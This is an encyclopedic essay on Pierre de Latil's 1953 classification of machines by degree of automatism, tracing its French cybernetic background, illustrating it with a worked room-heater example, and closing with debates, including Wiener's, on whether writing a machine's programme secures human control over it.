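# Pierre de Latil's 1953 classification of machines by degree of automatism

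## Machines, feedback and classification before 1953

Pierre de Latil's classification ranks artefacts by their degree of automatism, meaning how much control over their action has passed from the user to the machine. Simple hand tools rank at zero, and machines that correct and adapt their own action rank far higher. De Latil published the scale in *La pensée artificielle* (1953), a popular introduction to cybernetics that came out in English in 1956 as *Thinking by Machine*. The scale's vocabulary was new, since engineers, mathematicians and physiologists had pooled their ideas about control only in the 1940s. At least two earlier classifications of machines partly overlapped with his.

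De Latil (born 1903 or 1905, accounts differ; died 2001) was the science correspondent of the newspaper *Le Figaro* and also wrote science books for children. He belonged to the Cercle d'études cybernétiques, a Paris study group dating from 1949 that held fourteen sessions between 1951 and 1953. In January 1951 he attended a Paris conference on calculating machines and human thought. Carpenter (2018) notes in *A Meeting that Missed its Mark* that he registered simply as a man of letters. His book followed two years later and sold very well. Carpenter adds that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, personally approved of it, and that Isaac Asimov wrote a foreword for the English version. De Latil continued to make predictions, and in 1959 he shocked French librarians by suggesting that the national library would one day fit into six square centimetres.

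### Programme, servomechanism, feedback

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in living things and machines, a definition taken from the subtitle of the book that named the field, Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948). French writers liked to recall the book's Paris origin. Enrique Freymann of the publishing house Hermann proposed it to Wiener over lunch in 1947 and had a manuscript three months later. To name the subject, Wiener first considered the Greek for "messenger", but *angelos* sounded too much like "angel", so he settled on a word derived from the Greek for "steersman". No French translation of *Cybernetics* appeared until 2014. *‘French’ Cybernetics* (Johnson, 2014) shows that much of the work of explaining cybernetics to French readers fell to three members of the Cercle: the mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, the electronics specialist Albert Ducrocq and de Latil.

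All three relied on a few engineering ideas. One was the programme, the sequence or rule of action that people have built into a machine. A player piano's programme is the pattern of holes in its paper roll, and the piano plays the notes in the same order at the same intervals even if half the strings are broken.

A servomechanism is a powered device that carries out a weak command signal with much greater force. In power steering, for example, the driver's light turn of the wheel sets the direction, and a pump or motor supplies the force. Guilbaud described this arrangement as a separation between the source of energy and the origin of the commands. Ducrocq gave an extreme example of the disproportion between command and effect, in which a candle flame sets off a hydrogen bomb through a photoelectric cell, amplifiers and relays.

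Feedback returns information about a machine's result to its input, so that the result corrects the action. *The Things We Do* introduces it with the flush toilet. After a flush, a float in the tank drops with the water and opens the inlet valve, then rises as the tank refills and closes the valve. When water pressure is low, the float keeps the valve open longer and the tank still fills, whereas a fixed programme that opened the valve for forty seconds would leave the tank half empty.

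Feedback was in use long before it had a general name. The governor of a steam engine reduces the flow of steam when the engine runs too fast, and Maxwell published the mathematics of it in 1868. According to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, people in many trades still had to rediscover feedback independently, in thermostats, power supplies and telephone amplifiers.

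### Why French needed several words for control

English writers on cybernetics could use the single word "control" for giving an order, making another part of the system follow it, and correcting the outcome when it drifts. The French word *contrôle* is narrower and ordinarily means checking after the event, as when an inspector looks at tickets. Johnson found that the French authors therefore used several terms to cover the English idea.

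*Commande* is the order itself, which comes before the action and runs one way. *Asservissement*, literally enslavement, is the subordination of the effector, the part of a system that acts on the world, to the part that directs it. Guilbaud traced the prefix "servo" to this word, and de Latil similarly wrote of master and slave mechanisms. *Régulation* is associated with equilibrium and means holding a system steady by removing departures from the intended state.

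Ducrocq's example of a ship helps to distinguish these. The captain names the destination, the pilot works out a course, and the helmsman steers it. This one-way chain would be enough on a still sea, but in practice the ship drifts, so the pilot compares the actual course with the intended one and sends the helmsman corrections, which form a loop on top of the chain. Ducrocq reserved the term *asservissement*, in the cybernetic sense, for the loop. Guilbaud used it more broadly, for any coupling in which one element gives form to the work of another. French therefore had a richer vocabulary than English, and although its terms were not used consistently, they made it easier to ask whether a machine only carries out an order or also corrects the outcome.

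De Latil was also more particular than his colleagues about the word "error", which control engineers use for the gap between the result aimed at and the result obtained. He rejected *erreur* and wrote *écart* (deviation), insisting that machines do not make errors. His objection is sensible, because "error" suggests a faulty judgement, and hence something in the machine that judges. In a cold room, the difference between the temperature set and the temperature reached is the signal on which a thermostat runs, not a mistake it has made.

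### Lafitte's passive, active and reflex machines

Jacques Lafitte (1884–1966), a French engineer, published *Réflexions sur la science des machines* in 1932, sixteen years before Wiener's book. He wanted a science of machines, which he called mechanology, that would explain the differences between existing machines much as biology explains the differences between organisms. He defined a machine as any organised body that people have built, which included buildings. He classified machines by their internal organisation, particularly their relation to an external energy supply and how that relation determines the way they work, regardless of their use or their designers' intentions.

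Passive machines neither transform energy nor pass it on, but their shape, mass or volume supports or guides the movement of other things. Lafitte's examples include the post, the column, the float and the raft, and Monoskop's *Jacques Lafitte* adds roads, primitive shelters and bowls.

Active machines take in energy from outside and transform or transmit it. Lafitte included tools in general in this class. The operation of an active machine changes only when its energy supply changes or a person intervenes. Other changes in its surroundings do not affect it.

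Reflex machines do all this and also modify their own working through an organ sensitive to their surroundings. An engine with a governor and a self-steering torpedo are both reflex machines. Feedback plainly belongs in this class, the highest in Lafitte's scheme, although he did not speak of feedback and did not have the later concept of information. He allowed for subclasses based on structural complexity.

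He also thought of the order as a history, in which a machine of a higher type repeats in its structure the types that came before it. Watt's steam engine, for example, is a reflex machine because it has a governor, but the engine it regulates descends from Newcomen's, which had no such regulation and was only active.

All this looks like a forerunner of de Latil's ladder from tools to self-correcting machines, and Lafitte and de Latil moved in the same circle. *L'impossible constitution d'une théorie générale des machines?* (2009) lists Lafitte among the members of the Cercle d'études cybernétiques in the early 1950s, along with Louis Couffignal, a specialist in calculating machines, and the mathematician Jacques Riguet, each of whom had his own general theory of machines. Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent (2018), in *French Philosophy of Technology*, likewise describe the Cercle as a meeting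 point for people who hoped to found a science of machines. De Latil may well have heard Lafitte talk, but there is no evidence that he used Lafitte's work. Johnson reviews the forerunners cited by de Latil, Guilbaud and Ducrocq, and credits only Guilbaud, writing in 1954, with discussing Lafitte. He reports that de Latil cites Pascal, Descartes, the physiologist Claude Bernard, Couffignal and Ampère, who had used the word *cybernétique* for a part of the science of government.

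### The 1943 classification of behaviour

The other classification came out of the war, during which Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces to that work a short paper that became central to the founding of the field. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) considers only an object's output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and how that output relates to its input (outside events that change the object), leaving out its internal structure. The paper defines behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, a definition that covers cats, torpedoes and thrown stones.

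They then divided behaviour in two, kept one half, and divided that half again. They first separated active behaviour, in which the object itself is the source of the energy in its output, from passive behaviour, in which it is not. A thrown stone behaves passively, as does a soaring bird, which controls energy that remains outside it.

The paper calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. Otherwise the behaviour is purposeless, or random. The paper rejects the common view that all machines have purposes. People design roulette wheels specifically to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final state. A gun can be fired at a target or at random. A torpedo with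 a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because the goal is intrinsic to its working, and the paper reserves the word "servomechanism" for such machines. This is narrower than the French usage, which was based on the amplification of a weak command.

Rosenblueth and colleagues in turn divide purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. They mean only negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain an output that would otherwise overshoot it. (In positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, the returned output adds to the input and corrects nothing.) A snake striking at a frog receives no signals from the frog once the strike has begun, so its behaviour is purposeful without feedback. This is in some tension with their statement that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They reconcile the two by when the signals are used. The snake needs a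 signal from the frog before it strikes, while feedback behaviour in their sense uses signals from the goal during the action.

Feedback can also go wrong. If a machine following a moving light overshoots badly, the correction may overshoot the other way, and the swings grow until the machine misses the light altogether. The paper compares this with the shaking of patients with damage to the cerebellum, which gets worse as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

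Finally, feedback behaviour may be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, without prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Shooting with a bow or a sling requires a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that people may be capable of quite high orders of prediction, while other mammals may be limited to low ones.

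They acknowledged the scheme's weaknesses. Each division picks out one interesting feature and leaves a shapeless remainder, the criteria change from one division to the next, and the definition of purposeful behaviour is vague enough to be, in their words, "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept of purpose because they found it useful. The 1943 paper also redefined "teleology" to mean only purpose controlled by feedback. The word had fallen into disrepute because it suggested causes that come after their effects. Rosenblueth and Wiener returned to the subject in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950).

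Lafitte sorted objects by how they are built, while Rosenblueth and colleagues sorted behaviour, regardless of how the object was built. Feedback distinguishes Lafitte's highest class, the reflex machines. In the 1943 scheme, feedback is the basis of the third division, and prediction is the basis of a further one. Lafitte would therefore class both a governed steam engine and a gun-layer that anticipates an aircraft's path as reflex machines, but the 1943 scheme separates them. Neither classification ranks machines by the share of the work of direction that a person has handed over to them.

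### Paris, January 1951

People were discussing that question at the conference de Latil attended. Couffignal organised it at the Institut Blaise Pascal, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation, under the title "Les machines à calculer et la pensée humaine". About 270 people came and heard 38 papers over six days. Wiener spoke, as did the British researchers W. Ross Ashby, on his self-stabilising homeostat, and W. Grey Walter, on his small wheeled robots, the tortoises. De Latil's book has a photograph of the three with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch.

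Carpenter judges the meeting a missed opportunity. Hardly anyone there seems to have grasped what the stored-program computer would change. Such a machine holds its instructions in memory along with its data, so it can do any calculation for which someone writes a program. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge described a working example, EDSAC, but the proceedings record no discussion of his talk. Couffignal's planned machine did not store its program. François-Henri Raymond was already working on a stored-program computer, but spoke about analogue machines because Couffignal had asked him to. Only one speaker mentioned Alan Turing. Carpenter concedes that this is easy to see sixty years on. Mouyssinat (2019), in *Naissance de l'intelligence artificielle*, judges the conference more favourably, counting it as a major event in the history of artificial intelligence.

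Mouyssinat's account of the proceedings also shows disagreement about basic terms. As soon as Ashby's paper ended, the neurophysiologist Louis Lapicque attacked it, saying that the homeostat was a very poor likeness of the human brain. Others tried to calm things by calling it a quarrel over words. When one participant suggested that a machine shows imagination if it meets conditions nobody foresaw, Georges Boulanger, a professor from Mons, asked whether a broken-down engine was therefore imaginative. The mathematician André Lichnerowicz complained that nobody had yet clearly defined "machine" and proposed a definition in terms of mathematical structures. Couffignal defined it more plainly as a set of material parts, lifeless or even living, that replaces a person in an operation people have defined in advance. De Latil's own scale also rests on the idea of replacement. He cites Couffignal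 in his book, though Johnson mentions only Couffignal's work on computation.

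## The scale of 1953, from hand tool to adaptive machine

De Latil set out his scale in the chapter "Le règne artificiel" (the artificial kingdom), a title that places manufactured things beside the animal, vegetable and mineral kingdoms of natural history. He also summarised the scale in a table, which Gallimard printed separately from the text. A French defence library lists the table in its record for the book, Latil (1953), *Introduction à la Cybernétique*, and Johnson reproduces it from the back flap. Johnson comments on the zero, second, third and fourth degrees, but does not describe the first or say how many lie above the fourth. Descriptions of the degrees here must rely on his summary rather than de Latil's own wording.

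### The machine as a recorder of thought

De Latil ranked machines by how much of their own thinking people have delegated to them. He called the machine an *enregistreur de pensée*, a recorder of thought, and held that at every degree of automatism it takes over some reasoning it has recorded (p. 47). The roll of a player piano, for instance, stores somebody's decisions about the notes, so nobody has to make them again. The "artificial thought" of the book's title is this stored human thought. Johnson calls the title something of a rhetorical trap for readers who expect a book about machines that think.

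De Latil's scale ranks a machine by the kind of decision people have handed over to it, and the number of decisions hardly matters. The punched cards for a brocade may hold thousands of decisions and the float valve in a toilet tank only one, yet the valve ranks above the loom because it has feedback. Its action depends on the water level, while the loom follows a rigid programme of choices that somebody made beforehand.

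| Degree of automatism | Johnson's description | Illustration (not de Latil's) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Simple hand-held tool | A shovel for feeding a stove |
| First | No description | None |
| Second | Rigid programme, typical of classical mechanics | A heater that runs at constant power |
| Third | Flexible, "sensitive" programme that reacts to variations in the surroundings | A heater with an outdoor sensor |
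| Fourth | Reactive and adaptive systems of the cybernetic era | A heater with a room thermometer |

At degree zero, the user supplies the effort and makes every decision about where it goes. Ducrocq's history of machines, published two years after de Latil's classification, moves from the tool, which runs on the body's energy, to the machine, which transforms energy for a particular action. There is no evidence that de Latil's first degree was the same as Ducrocq's machine, though such a machine would fit between the hand tool and the rigid programme.

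The second degree covers machines whose sequence of action is fixed. Guilbaud's examples were clockwork, punched-card looms and player pianos. Ducrocq pointed out that a chain of mechanical links lets one command set off many movements, but every added link brings a little looseness, and the machine soon loses precision. Factories that needed accuracy broke the chain and put a worker at the gap to watch the output and correct deviations, which supplied the feedback the machine lacked.

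De Latil thought machines moved beyond rigid programmes in the twentieth century, first with sensitive programmes and then with the adaptive machines of the fourth degree. He credited both to electronics, and wrote that the decisive advance was to escape the inertia of moving metal parts by using the electron (p. 246). This history is too tidy, because Watt was fitting governors, which work by feedback, to steam engines in the 1780s, before Jacquard built his punched-card loom, a classic example of a rigid programme. Electronics made feedback faster and much easier to apply, but the degrees work better as an order of delegation than as a chronology. Guilbaud was more cautious about dividing machines into classes. He thought the contrast between rigid and responsive machines was a matter of progress from one machine to the next, with many devices gaining layers of adjustment, each subordinate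 to another.

### A heated room: from the third degree to the fourth

The boundary between the third and fourth degrees is the hardest to place, because the descriptions "reacts to variations" and "reactive and adaptive" sound much alike. On one reading, a third-degree machine measures something that may disturb the result, while a fourth-degree machine measures the result itself. The following example illustrates that reading and does not come from de Latil.

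Suppose that a room settles at a temperature given by

room temperature = outdoor temperature + *g* × heater power,

where *g* is 2 °C per kilowatt. It is 0 °C outdoors and the target is 20 °C. The first heater always runs at 10 kW. The second has an outdoor sensor, which sets its power in kilowatts at (20 − outdoor temperature)/2. The third has a thermometer in the room and runs at 10 + 9 × (20 − room temperature). Under these conditions all three run at 10 kW and hold the room at exactly 20 °C.

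Two things can then go wrong. The outdoor temperature can fall to −10 °C, or it can stay at 0 °C while someone opens a window and lets out so much heat that *g* drops to 1 °C per kilowatt.

| Heater | Normal conditions | Outdoors at −10 °C | Window open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant power | 20 °C | 10 °C | 10 °C |
| Outdoor sensor | 20 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Room thermometer (feedback) | 20 °C | about 19.5 °C | 19 °C |

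The outdoor sensor does best in the cold spell. It raises the power to 15 kW, exactly the amount needed, because the designer knew how outdoor temperature affects the room and built this into the rule. The feedback heater supplies extra power only while a deviation remains, so the room settles about half a degree too cold, where the deviation produces the extra 4.7 kW needed to hold it there. This kind of feedback divides the deviation that would otherwise occur by 1 + 9*g*. With *g* at 2, it cuts a shortfall of 10 °C by a factor of 19.

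When a window is opened, the order reverses and the feedback heater does better than the second heater. The outdoor temperature has not changed, so the second heater stays at 10 kW and the room gets as cold as it would without a sensor. The feedback heater raises its power to 19 kW and the room cools by only one degree, even if the designer never considered open windows.

A third-degree machine can deal, perhaps perfectly, with the disturbances its designers foresaw and gave it sensors for. A fourth-degree machine can also counter unforeseen disturbances, provided they affect the result it measures and it has enough power to oppose them. However, it can start correcting only after a deviation appears. Raising the multiplier above 9 would make the remaining deviation smaller, but a slow thermometer could then cause the growing swings that the 1943 paper had described. De Latil also discussed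 delay (p. 104).

The two methods can also be combined. A heater that runs at (20 − outdoor temperature)/2 + 9 × (20 − room temperature) holds the room at 20 °C in the cold spell and 19 °C with the window open, the best figure from each column. This combination resembles Guilbaud's layers of adjustment, and it shows that the degrees can describe parts of a machine as well as whole machines.

### Who, what and how

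Even the feedback heater does not set its own target of 20 °C. McGill University's *Tool Module* on cybernetics makes the same point with a thermostat set at 21 °C. It keeps the room near that temperature, but if people want 25 °C, somebody has to change the setting from outside. Machines that use feedback can still differ in how much their users decide for them.

According to Johnson, de Latil's table ranks the higher, cybernetic degrees by the relative freedom of the *qui*, the *quoi* and the *comment* (who, what and how). Johnson does not define these terms, but quotes a passage in which de Latil wrote that people enlarge their "who" each time they give themselves new artificial organs, whether detectors or machines that act, because each brings more of the world into the system they keep in balance (pp. 316, 320). "Who" thus seems to mean the acting system, with its organs and its limits.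 "What" most naturally means the intended result, and "how" the means of reaching it.

On this reading, the feedback heater has a little freedom in the "how", since its power varies with circumstances. The "what" is fixed at a temperature of 20 °C. The "who" is also fixed, because the heater cannot acquire a second thermometer or another radiator.

A single numbered scale tends to hide the difficulty of ranking machines by three aspects at once. Even if each aspect were either free or fixed, there would be eight combinations, some with no obvious order. One machine might choose its own target but pursue it by a fixed method, while another might work out new methods for a target that people had set. To rank one above the other, de Latil would have needed a rule about whether freedom to choose a target counts for more than freedom to choose a method, but Johnson reports no such rule.

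### The tortoise and the homeostat

Two British machines from the late 1940s illustrate these aspects. Grey Walter's tortoises had three wheels, two motors and two vacuum tubes under a loose shell. One motor drove the front wheel, and the other turned the steering column, which carried a photocell that always faced the same way as the wheel. In the dark the steering motor kept turning, so the tortoise wandered in loops while the photocell swept the room. Moderate light stopped the steering motor, and the tortoise headed for the light. Very bright light restarted it, and the tortoise swerved away.

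When the tortoise's shell hit an obstacle, it closed a switch, and the tortoise ignored the light and alternately pushed and turned until it was clear. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, so the bright lamp in the charging hutch no longer turned the tortoise away, and it drove in.

Each turn the machine makes changes the light on the photocell, and that light determines the next turn. The feedback loop therefore runs through the room, and the circuit contains no stored route. The heater with the outdoor sensor has no such loop, because its output does not affect the weather.

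*Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises* counts de Latil among the few contemporaries who saw what was new about the tortoises, which he called "revolutionary". He wrote that their behaviour was completely unpredictable and that their moods changed, so that one day they moved about as if happy and another day they seemed restless. This is generous language from a writer who did not accept that machines make errors. Battery charge explains some of the apparent moodiness, since a tortoise with a half-empty battery responds differently to the same lamp.

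De Latil also described Miso, a machine on much the same plan that Ducrocq built at Versailles in 1952 out of Meccano parts. It detected nearby objects by their electric charge and avoided them. A tortoise always turned the same way when it met an obstacle, but Ducrocq gave a later version of Miso a metal disc that added up its turns to each side. If Miso had turned 50 degrees to the right and 30 to the left, it would go left at the next obstacle. People had still fixed the rule, but the machine's response now depended on its past turns as well as its surroundings, a modest gain in freedom of how.

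Ashby's homeostat went further, because it could change its own connections. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet whose position set the current that the unit sent to the others, so each unit constantly disturbed the rest. While all four magnets stayed near the centre, the homeostat was an ordinary set of feedback loops. When a magnet moved too far, a stepping switch changed that unit's connections to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random. If the new setting also failed, the switch stepped again. The four switches together allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, arrangements. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the machine came to rest only when its behaviour kept the critical variable within the desired limits.

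The heater shows why this is a different ability. Suppose someone wires the room thermometer backwards, so that a colder room reduces the power. Ordinary feedback then makes matters worse, since the slightest chill reduces the heat and the room gets colder still. A heater built like the homeostat would try other wirings until the temperature stayed within its limits. Ashby called this principle ultrastability, and his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, uses it to help explain how the brain regulates so well.

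The tortoise can vary its path considerably but cannot change its circuit, while the homeostat can rearrange its circuit. In both cases, people decided what the machine would do. Grey Walter chose which level of light would attract a tortoise, and Ashby chose the limits for the magnets. Both machines fit the description of the fourth degree, though the homeostat could arguably be placed higher. Johnson does not say where de Latil ranked either of them.

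### Why the computer ranks low

In the early 1950s the French still called a computer a *calculatrice* or a *machine à calculer*. IBM France introduced the modern word, *ordinateur*, in 1955. De Latil gave these machines their own chapter and, as Johnson reports, assigned them a relatively low degree of automatism. They were automatic, and they calculated faster and more reliably than any person could. But their programme was rigid and completely determined, so they did not properly belong to cybernetics, despite their part in its early history (pp. 228, 247). De Latil thought they would seem especially astonishing for only a few more years. They impressed people because they were the newest electronic machines and did work that humans do with their brains (p. 246).

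Johnson does not give the computer's number in the table, but his description of it matches the second degree, which also includes the player piano. On that placement, a tortoise with two vacuum tubes would rank above ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, which had about 18,000 tubes. The scale does not measure speed, complexity or the difficulty of the task. Readers impressed by "electronic brains" needed to know that these are separate from the ability to correct an action.

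The ranking also suits the way most people used computers then, which was to prepare the data, run the calculation and read the answer. The French books on cybernetics mention digital computers that calculate missile trajectories, and if such a computer finishes before the launch, wind during the flight cannot change its results. De Latil's taste in computers may also have played a part. He criticised the "gigantism" of American machines and preferred the finesse of European science, citing Couffignal's research as his example. Couffignal put powerful calculating units ahead of program storage, which seriously set back French computing in the 1950s. Someone who took his machine as the model could easily have thought of a rigid programme as part of what a computer is.

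However, the ranking fails as a judgement about computers in general. A "completely determined" program does not distinguish the computer from the feedback heater, because people fixed the heater's rule, 10 + 9 × (20 − room temperature), just as firmly as any program for computing tables. The heater's action varies because the room temperature enters the rule while the heater is running.

A stored-program computer can do the same. Connected to a thermometer and a heater, it can run a program that repeatedly reads the temperature, calculates the power needed and sets the heater. It then corrects deviations just as the fourth-degree heater does. With a few more instructions, it could try a different rule whenever the temperature left its limits, as the homeostat tried different connections. Even if the program never changes, the heat supplied to the room depends on the temperature readings.

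Even a pure calculation can correct itself. To find the square root of 2, a program may start with 1.5, square it to get 2.25, which is too large, and replace the guess with the average of 1.5 and 2/1.5, which is about 1.417. Repeating the step gives 1.4142. The program compares a result with a target and uses the deviation to improve the next attempt, but it changes only a number in the machine's memory. It is unclear whether this would count as feedback in de Latil's sense, since the descriptions of the third and fourth degrees both concern a machine's response to its surroundings.

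De Latil's scale can meet the objection if it ranks machines by how people use them rather than by their hardware. The computer that controls the room's heater belongs in the fourth degree. If its operator unplugs the thermometer and feeds in last winter's readings on paper tape, the computer runs the same program and produces a list of heater settings, but it now belongs in the second degree with the player piano.

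## What de Latil concluded about purpose and human control

De Latil did not expect machines to rule people. In December 1948, *Le Monde* published an article on cybernetics by the priest Dominique Dubarle, subtitled "Towards a machine to govern the world". De Latil replied that at each stage of automation people delegate the programme to the machine and set the limits within which it runs (p. 314). This account of his argument relies on a summary by Johnson, who describes him as dismissive of popular fears that thinking machines would subjugate people.

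He also thought the phrase "thinking machine" was a mistake. He argued that crediting a machine with attention, memory, judgement or imagination is anthropomorphism, and that the problem of artificial thought is therefore a false problem (pp. 212–213). Yet he expected that as machines did more by themselves, people would have to question the faculties into which philosophers had traditionally divided the mind. He wrote that the study of the machine would become the basis of the study of man, and that this science would remain properly human.

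These two claims are compatible if the comparison is about how a system works. A thermostat and a warm-blooded animal both hold a temperature steady by feedback, so an engineer's account of the thermostat can help a physiologist understand the animal, and neither has to suppose that the thermostat feels cold. It is harder to see how de Latil could reserve every mental word for humans. If studying machines shows that some acts of memory need only a circuit, then "memory" may be a fair name for what the circuit does.

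His third conclusion was that the human species is in full evolution, because its machines are new organs that extend the human "who" (pp. 316, 320). This supports the first conclusion, since people don't fear being subjected to their own organs. But the description of machines as organs fits a telescope or a crane much better than a machine that steers itself. De Latil ranks the upper machines in his table partly by the freedom of their own "who", but later treats machines as part of the human "who". Johnson does not report how de Latil reconciled the two uses.

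### The tortoises in de Latil's own words

De Latil broke his rule against anthropomorphism early in the book. In a passage on the tortoises (pp. 29–30), reprinted in *Épigraphe*, he wrote that they feed on light, go hunting when hungry and rest when full. He was partly joking, and twice added "or, if you prefer" before giving the electrical version, in which a full belly is a charged battery. He put "learned" and "feelings" in inverted commas, but he wrote without any such signal that a tortoise remembers a collision, lets the fear of another outweigh the attraction of the light, and then recalls its goal.

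De Latil called the robot tortoise's behaviour "absolutely unpredictable" because of the complexity of the influences on it. He wrote that the old clockwork automata were "all of a piece", like the characters of a bad novelist, whereas a tortoise is divided between opposing tendencies. Several lamps in a room may attract or repel it, depending on their brightness and its battery. A person who tried to calculate the outcome would get lost, but the tortoise simply responds to their combined effect.

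"Absolutely" is too strong, because someone who knew the circuit, the battery charge, the position of each lamp and the starting direction could in principle predict at least a short run. But the passage poses a problem for the argument on p. 314, because Grey Walter designed the whole circuit, which was very simple, and de Latil still thought that nobody could say what the machine would do next.

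### Does writing the programme secure control?

The argument on p. 314 infers who is in charge of a machine from who supplied its programme. For a player piano the two are nearly the same, because whoever punches the roll chooses the tune, settles every note and knows in advance what the piano will play. With machines higher on the scale, a person may set the goal without choosing the means, or choose both and still be unable to predict the result.

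Grey Walter set the tortoise's goal but not its route, so its movements were hard to predict. He could still stop it easily, which is adequate control for a small robot in a living room. De Latil mentions one tortoise that had been "educated" to halt when its master clapped to warn it of an obstacle.

Ashby gave up more control over the means with the homeostat, since he set the limits for its magnets but did not choose the connections it settled on. De Latil could reply that Ashby remained in control because he had set those limits, just as a dog's owner can fence a garden without deciding where the dog walks. This is the best defence of de Latil's position, but it works only if the limits cover everything that matters and the machine cannot get past them.

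The defence is weakest for a machine that sets its own goal. Ducrocq compared a control system to a ship, where the helmsman and the pilot carry out what the captain decides. He expected machines to move up this chain and take over every post, which Johnson points out could include the captain's. De Latil's table also allows for degrees of freedom in the "what", the result a machine aims at. The builder of such a machine would have written a rule for choosing goals, without necessarily knowing which goal the rule would pick. This is still delegation in de Latil's sense, but the fact that the machine's powers were delegated does not mean that anyone can direct them now.

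### Canguilhem and Ruyer on where purpose comes from

The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem had already argued more fully that a machine's purpose comes from humans. His essay *Machine and Organism*, published in French in 1952, distinguished how a machine works from how it is constructed. Causes alone can explain how a machine runs, but explaining why it exists requires considering the people who made it and what they wanted from it.

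Canguilhem found this hidden purpose even in Descartes, who compared animals to machines and seemed to remove purpose from living bodies. In Descartes's account, God builds the body so that its parts will produce the right movements, so purpose has only moved back to the body's construction. De Latil's idea of the machine as a recorder of thought is similar, with human engineers in God's place.

Canguilhem held the same view of machines with feedback. He described a self-regulating machine as one on which people have grafted another machine, and thought servomechanisms and electronic automata only shift the question of how people and machines are related. A thermostat replaces the person who used to turn the heater up and down, but someone still chose the 20 °C setting and installed the thermometer.

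Canguilhem then argued that there is more purpose in a machine than in an organism, because engineers design each part of a machine for a narrow task, whereas a living organ can often do several jobs. He saw narrow purpose as characteristic of made things, and life as improvisation. He cited an experiment by the biologist Courrier, who moved a placenta from a pregnant rabbit's uterus into its abdominal cavity and removed the ovaries. The placentas left in the uterus aborted, but the one he had moved attached itself to the intestine and came to term, so the intestine had done the work of a uterus.

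By this standard, the homeostat is less purposive than a clock because its connections have no single assigned function. De Latil would rank it above the clock for the same reason. The two men were measuring different things, and de Latil's scale measures how far a machine can depart from a fixed plan, even if people planned for the departure.

Canguilhem also noted that organisms build, maintain, regulate and repair themselves, while a machine depends on a mechanic. He concluded that, as long as a machine cannot construct itself, it seems legitimate to regard living organisation as the basis of its purpose. The homeostat is a partial exception because it can recover from some faults in its own wiring, although it does so using switches that Ashby built.

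Canguilhem and de Latil largely agreed about machines as extensions of human organs. Canguilhem regarded machines as organs of the human species and discussed the German writer Ernst Kapp, who had argued in 1877 that the first tools prolonged the body, as a club lengthens the arm. Canguilhem admitted that this explanation fails for fire and the wheel, which prolong no organ. De Latil's version avoids the problem because he wrote of adding new organs, so a radar set counts even though no part of the human body resembles it.

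Raymond Ruyer, another French philosopher, questioned whether a machine could originate even the information it handles. He published an article on the myths and realities of cybernetics in 1952 and a book on the origin of information in 1954. According to a *Notes critiques* review of the book's English translation, Ruyer refused to accept information without an informer, or a framing consciousness. On this view, a loom's punched cards carry a pattern because someone intended it, and the loom only passes it on.

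Ruyer's related idea of self-survey means roughly that a conscious being is present to itself as a whole. *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*, a post on the blog footnotes2plato, explains that a machine lacks self-survey because an engineer assembles it part by part and its user surveys it only from outside. The thermometer and the radiator affect each other, but only a person sees them as a way to keep a room warm.

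Ruyer's position would give de Latil a reason to deny that machines judge, if information does need a conscious source. The homeostat again makes this less clear, because nobody chose its final wiring. Ruyer could answer that the wiring counts as a solution only because Ashby wanted the magnets near the centre.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had avoided this dispute in their 1943 paper by defining purpose as goal-directed behaviour, regardless of who built the object. Their approach is more useful for questions of control. If a homing torpedo turns towards the submarine that fired it, knowing that its purpose came from people doesn't help the crew.

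### Wiener on the purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had approved of de Latil's book, but he also made the most direct challenge to its reassurance. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described a common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He wrote that people often concluded from this that a machine must remain subject to its makers, who can interfere with it at any time. He rejected this attitude entirely, attributing it to "the man in the street" without naming de Latil.

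His main example was a program that played checkers. The simplest kind gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews past games to work out which weights would have best fitted the wins. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play such programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them. They were still clumsy in the endgame, mostly because they used the same strategy throughout.

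De Latil's premise holds because the programmer chose the factors, the method of learning and the goal of winning. But the programmer could not foresee the weights or the moves, and Wiener concluded that these machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. The escape is limited, since the program still plays checkers by the rules and anyone can switch it off.

Wiener's case is stronger when a machine acts quickly and its action cannot be undone. He argued that a switch is not enough because people also need to know when to use it. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot sense their position and so cannot stand. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose unsold stock could bankrupt the owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

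The factory does exactly what its programme requires. Wiener therefore urged people to make sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated the difference with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

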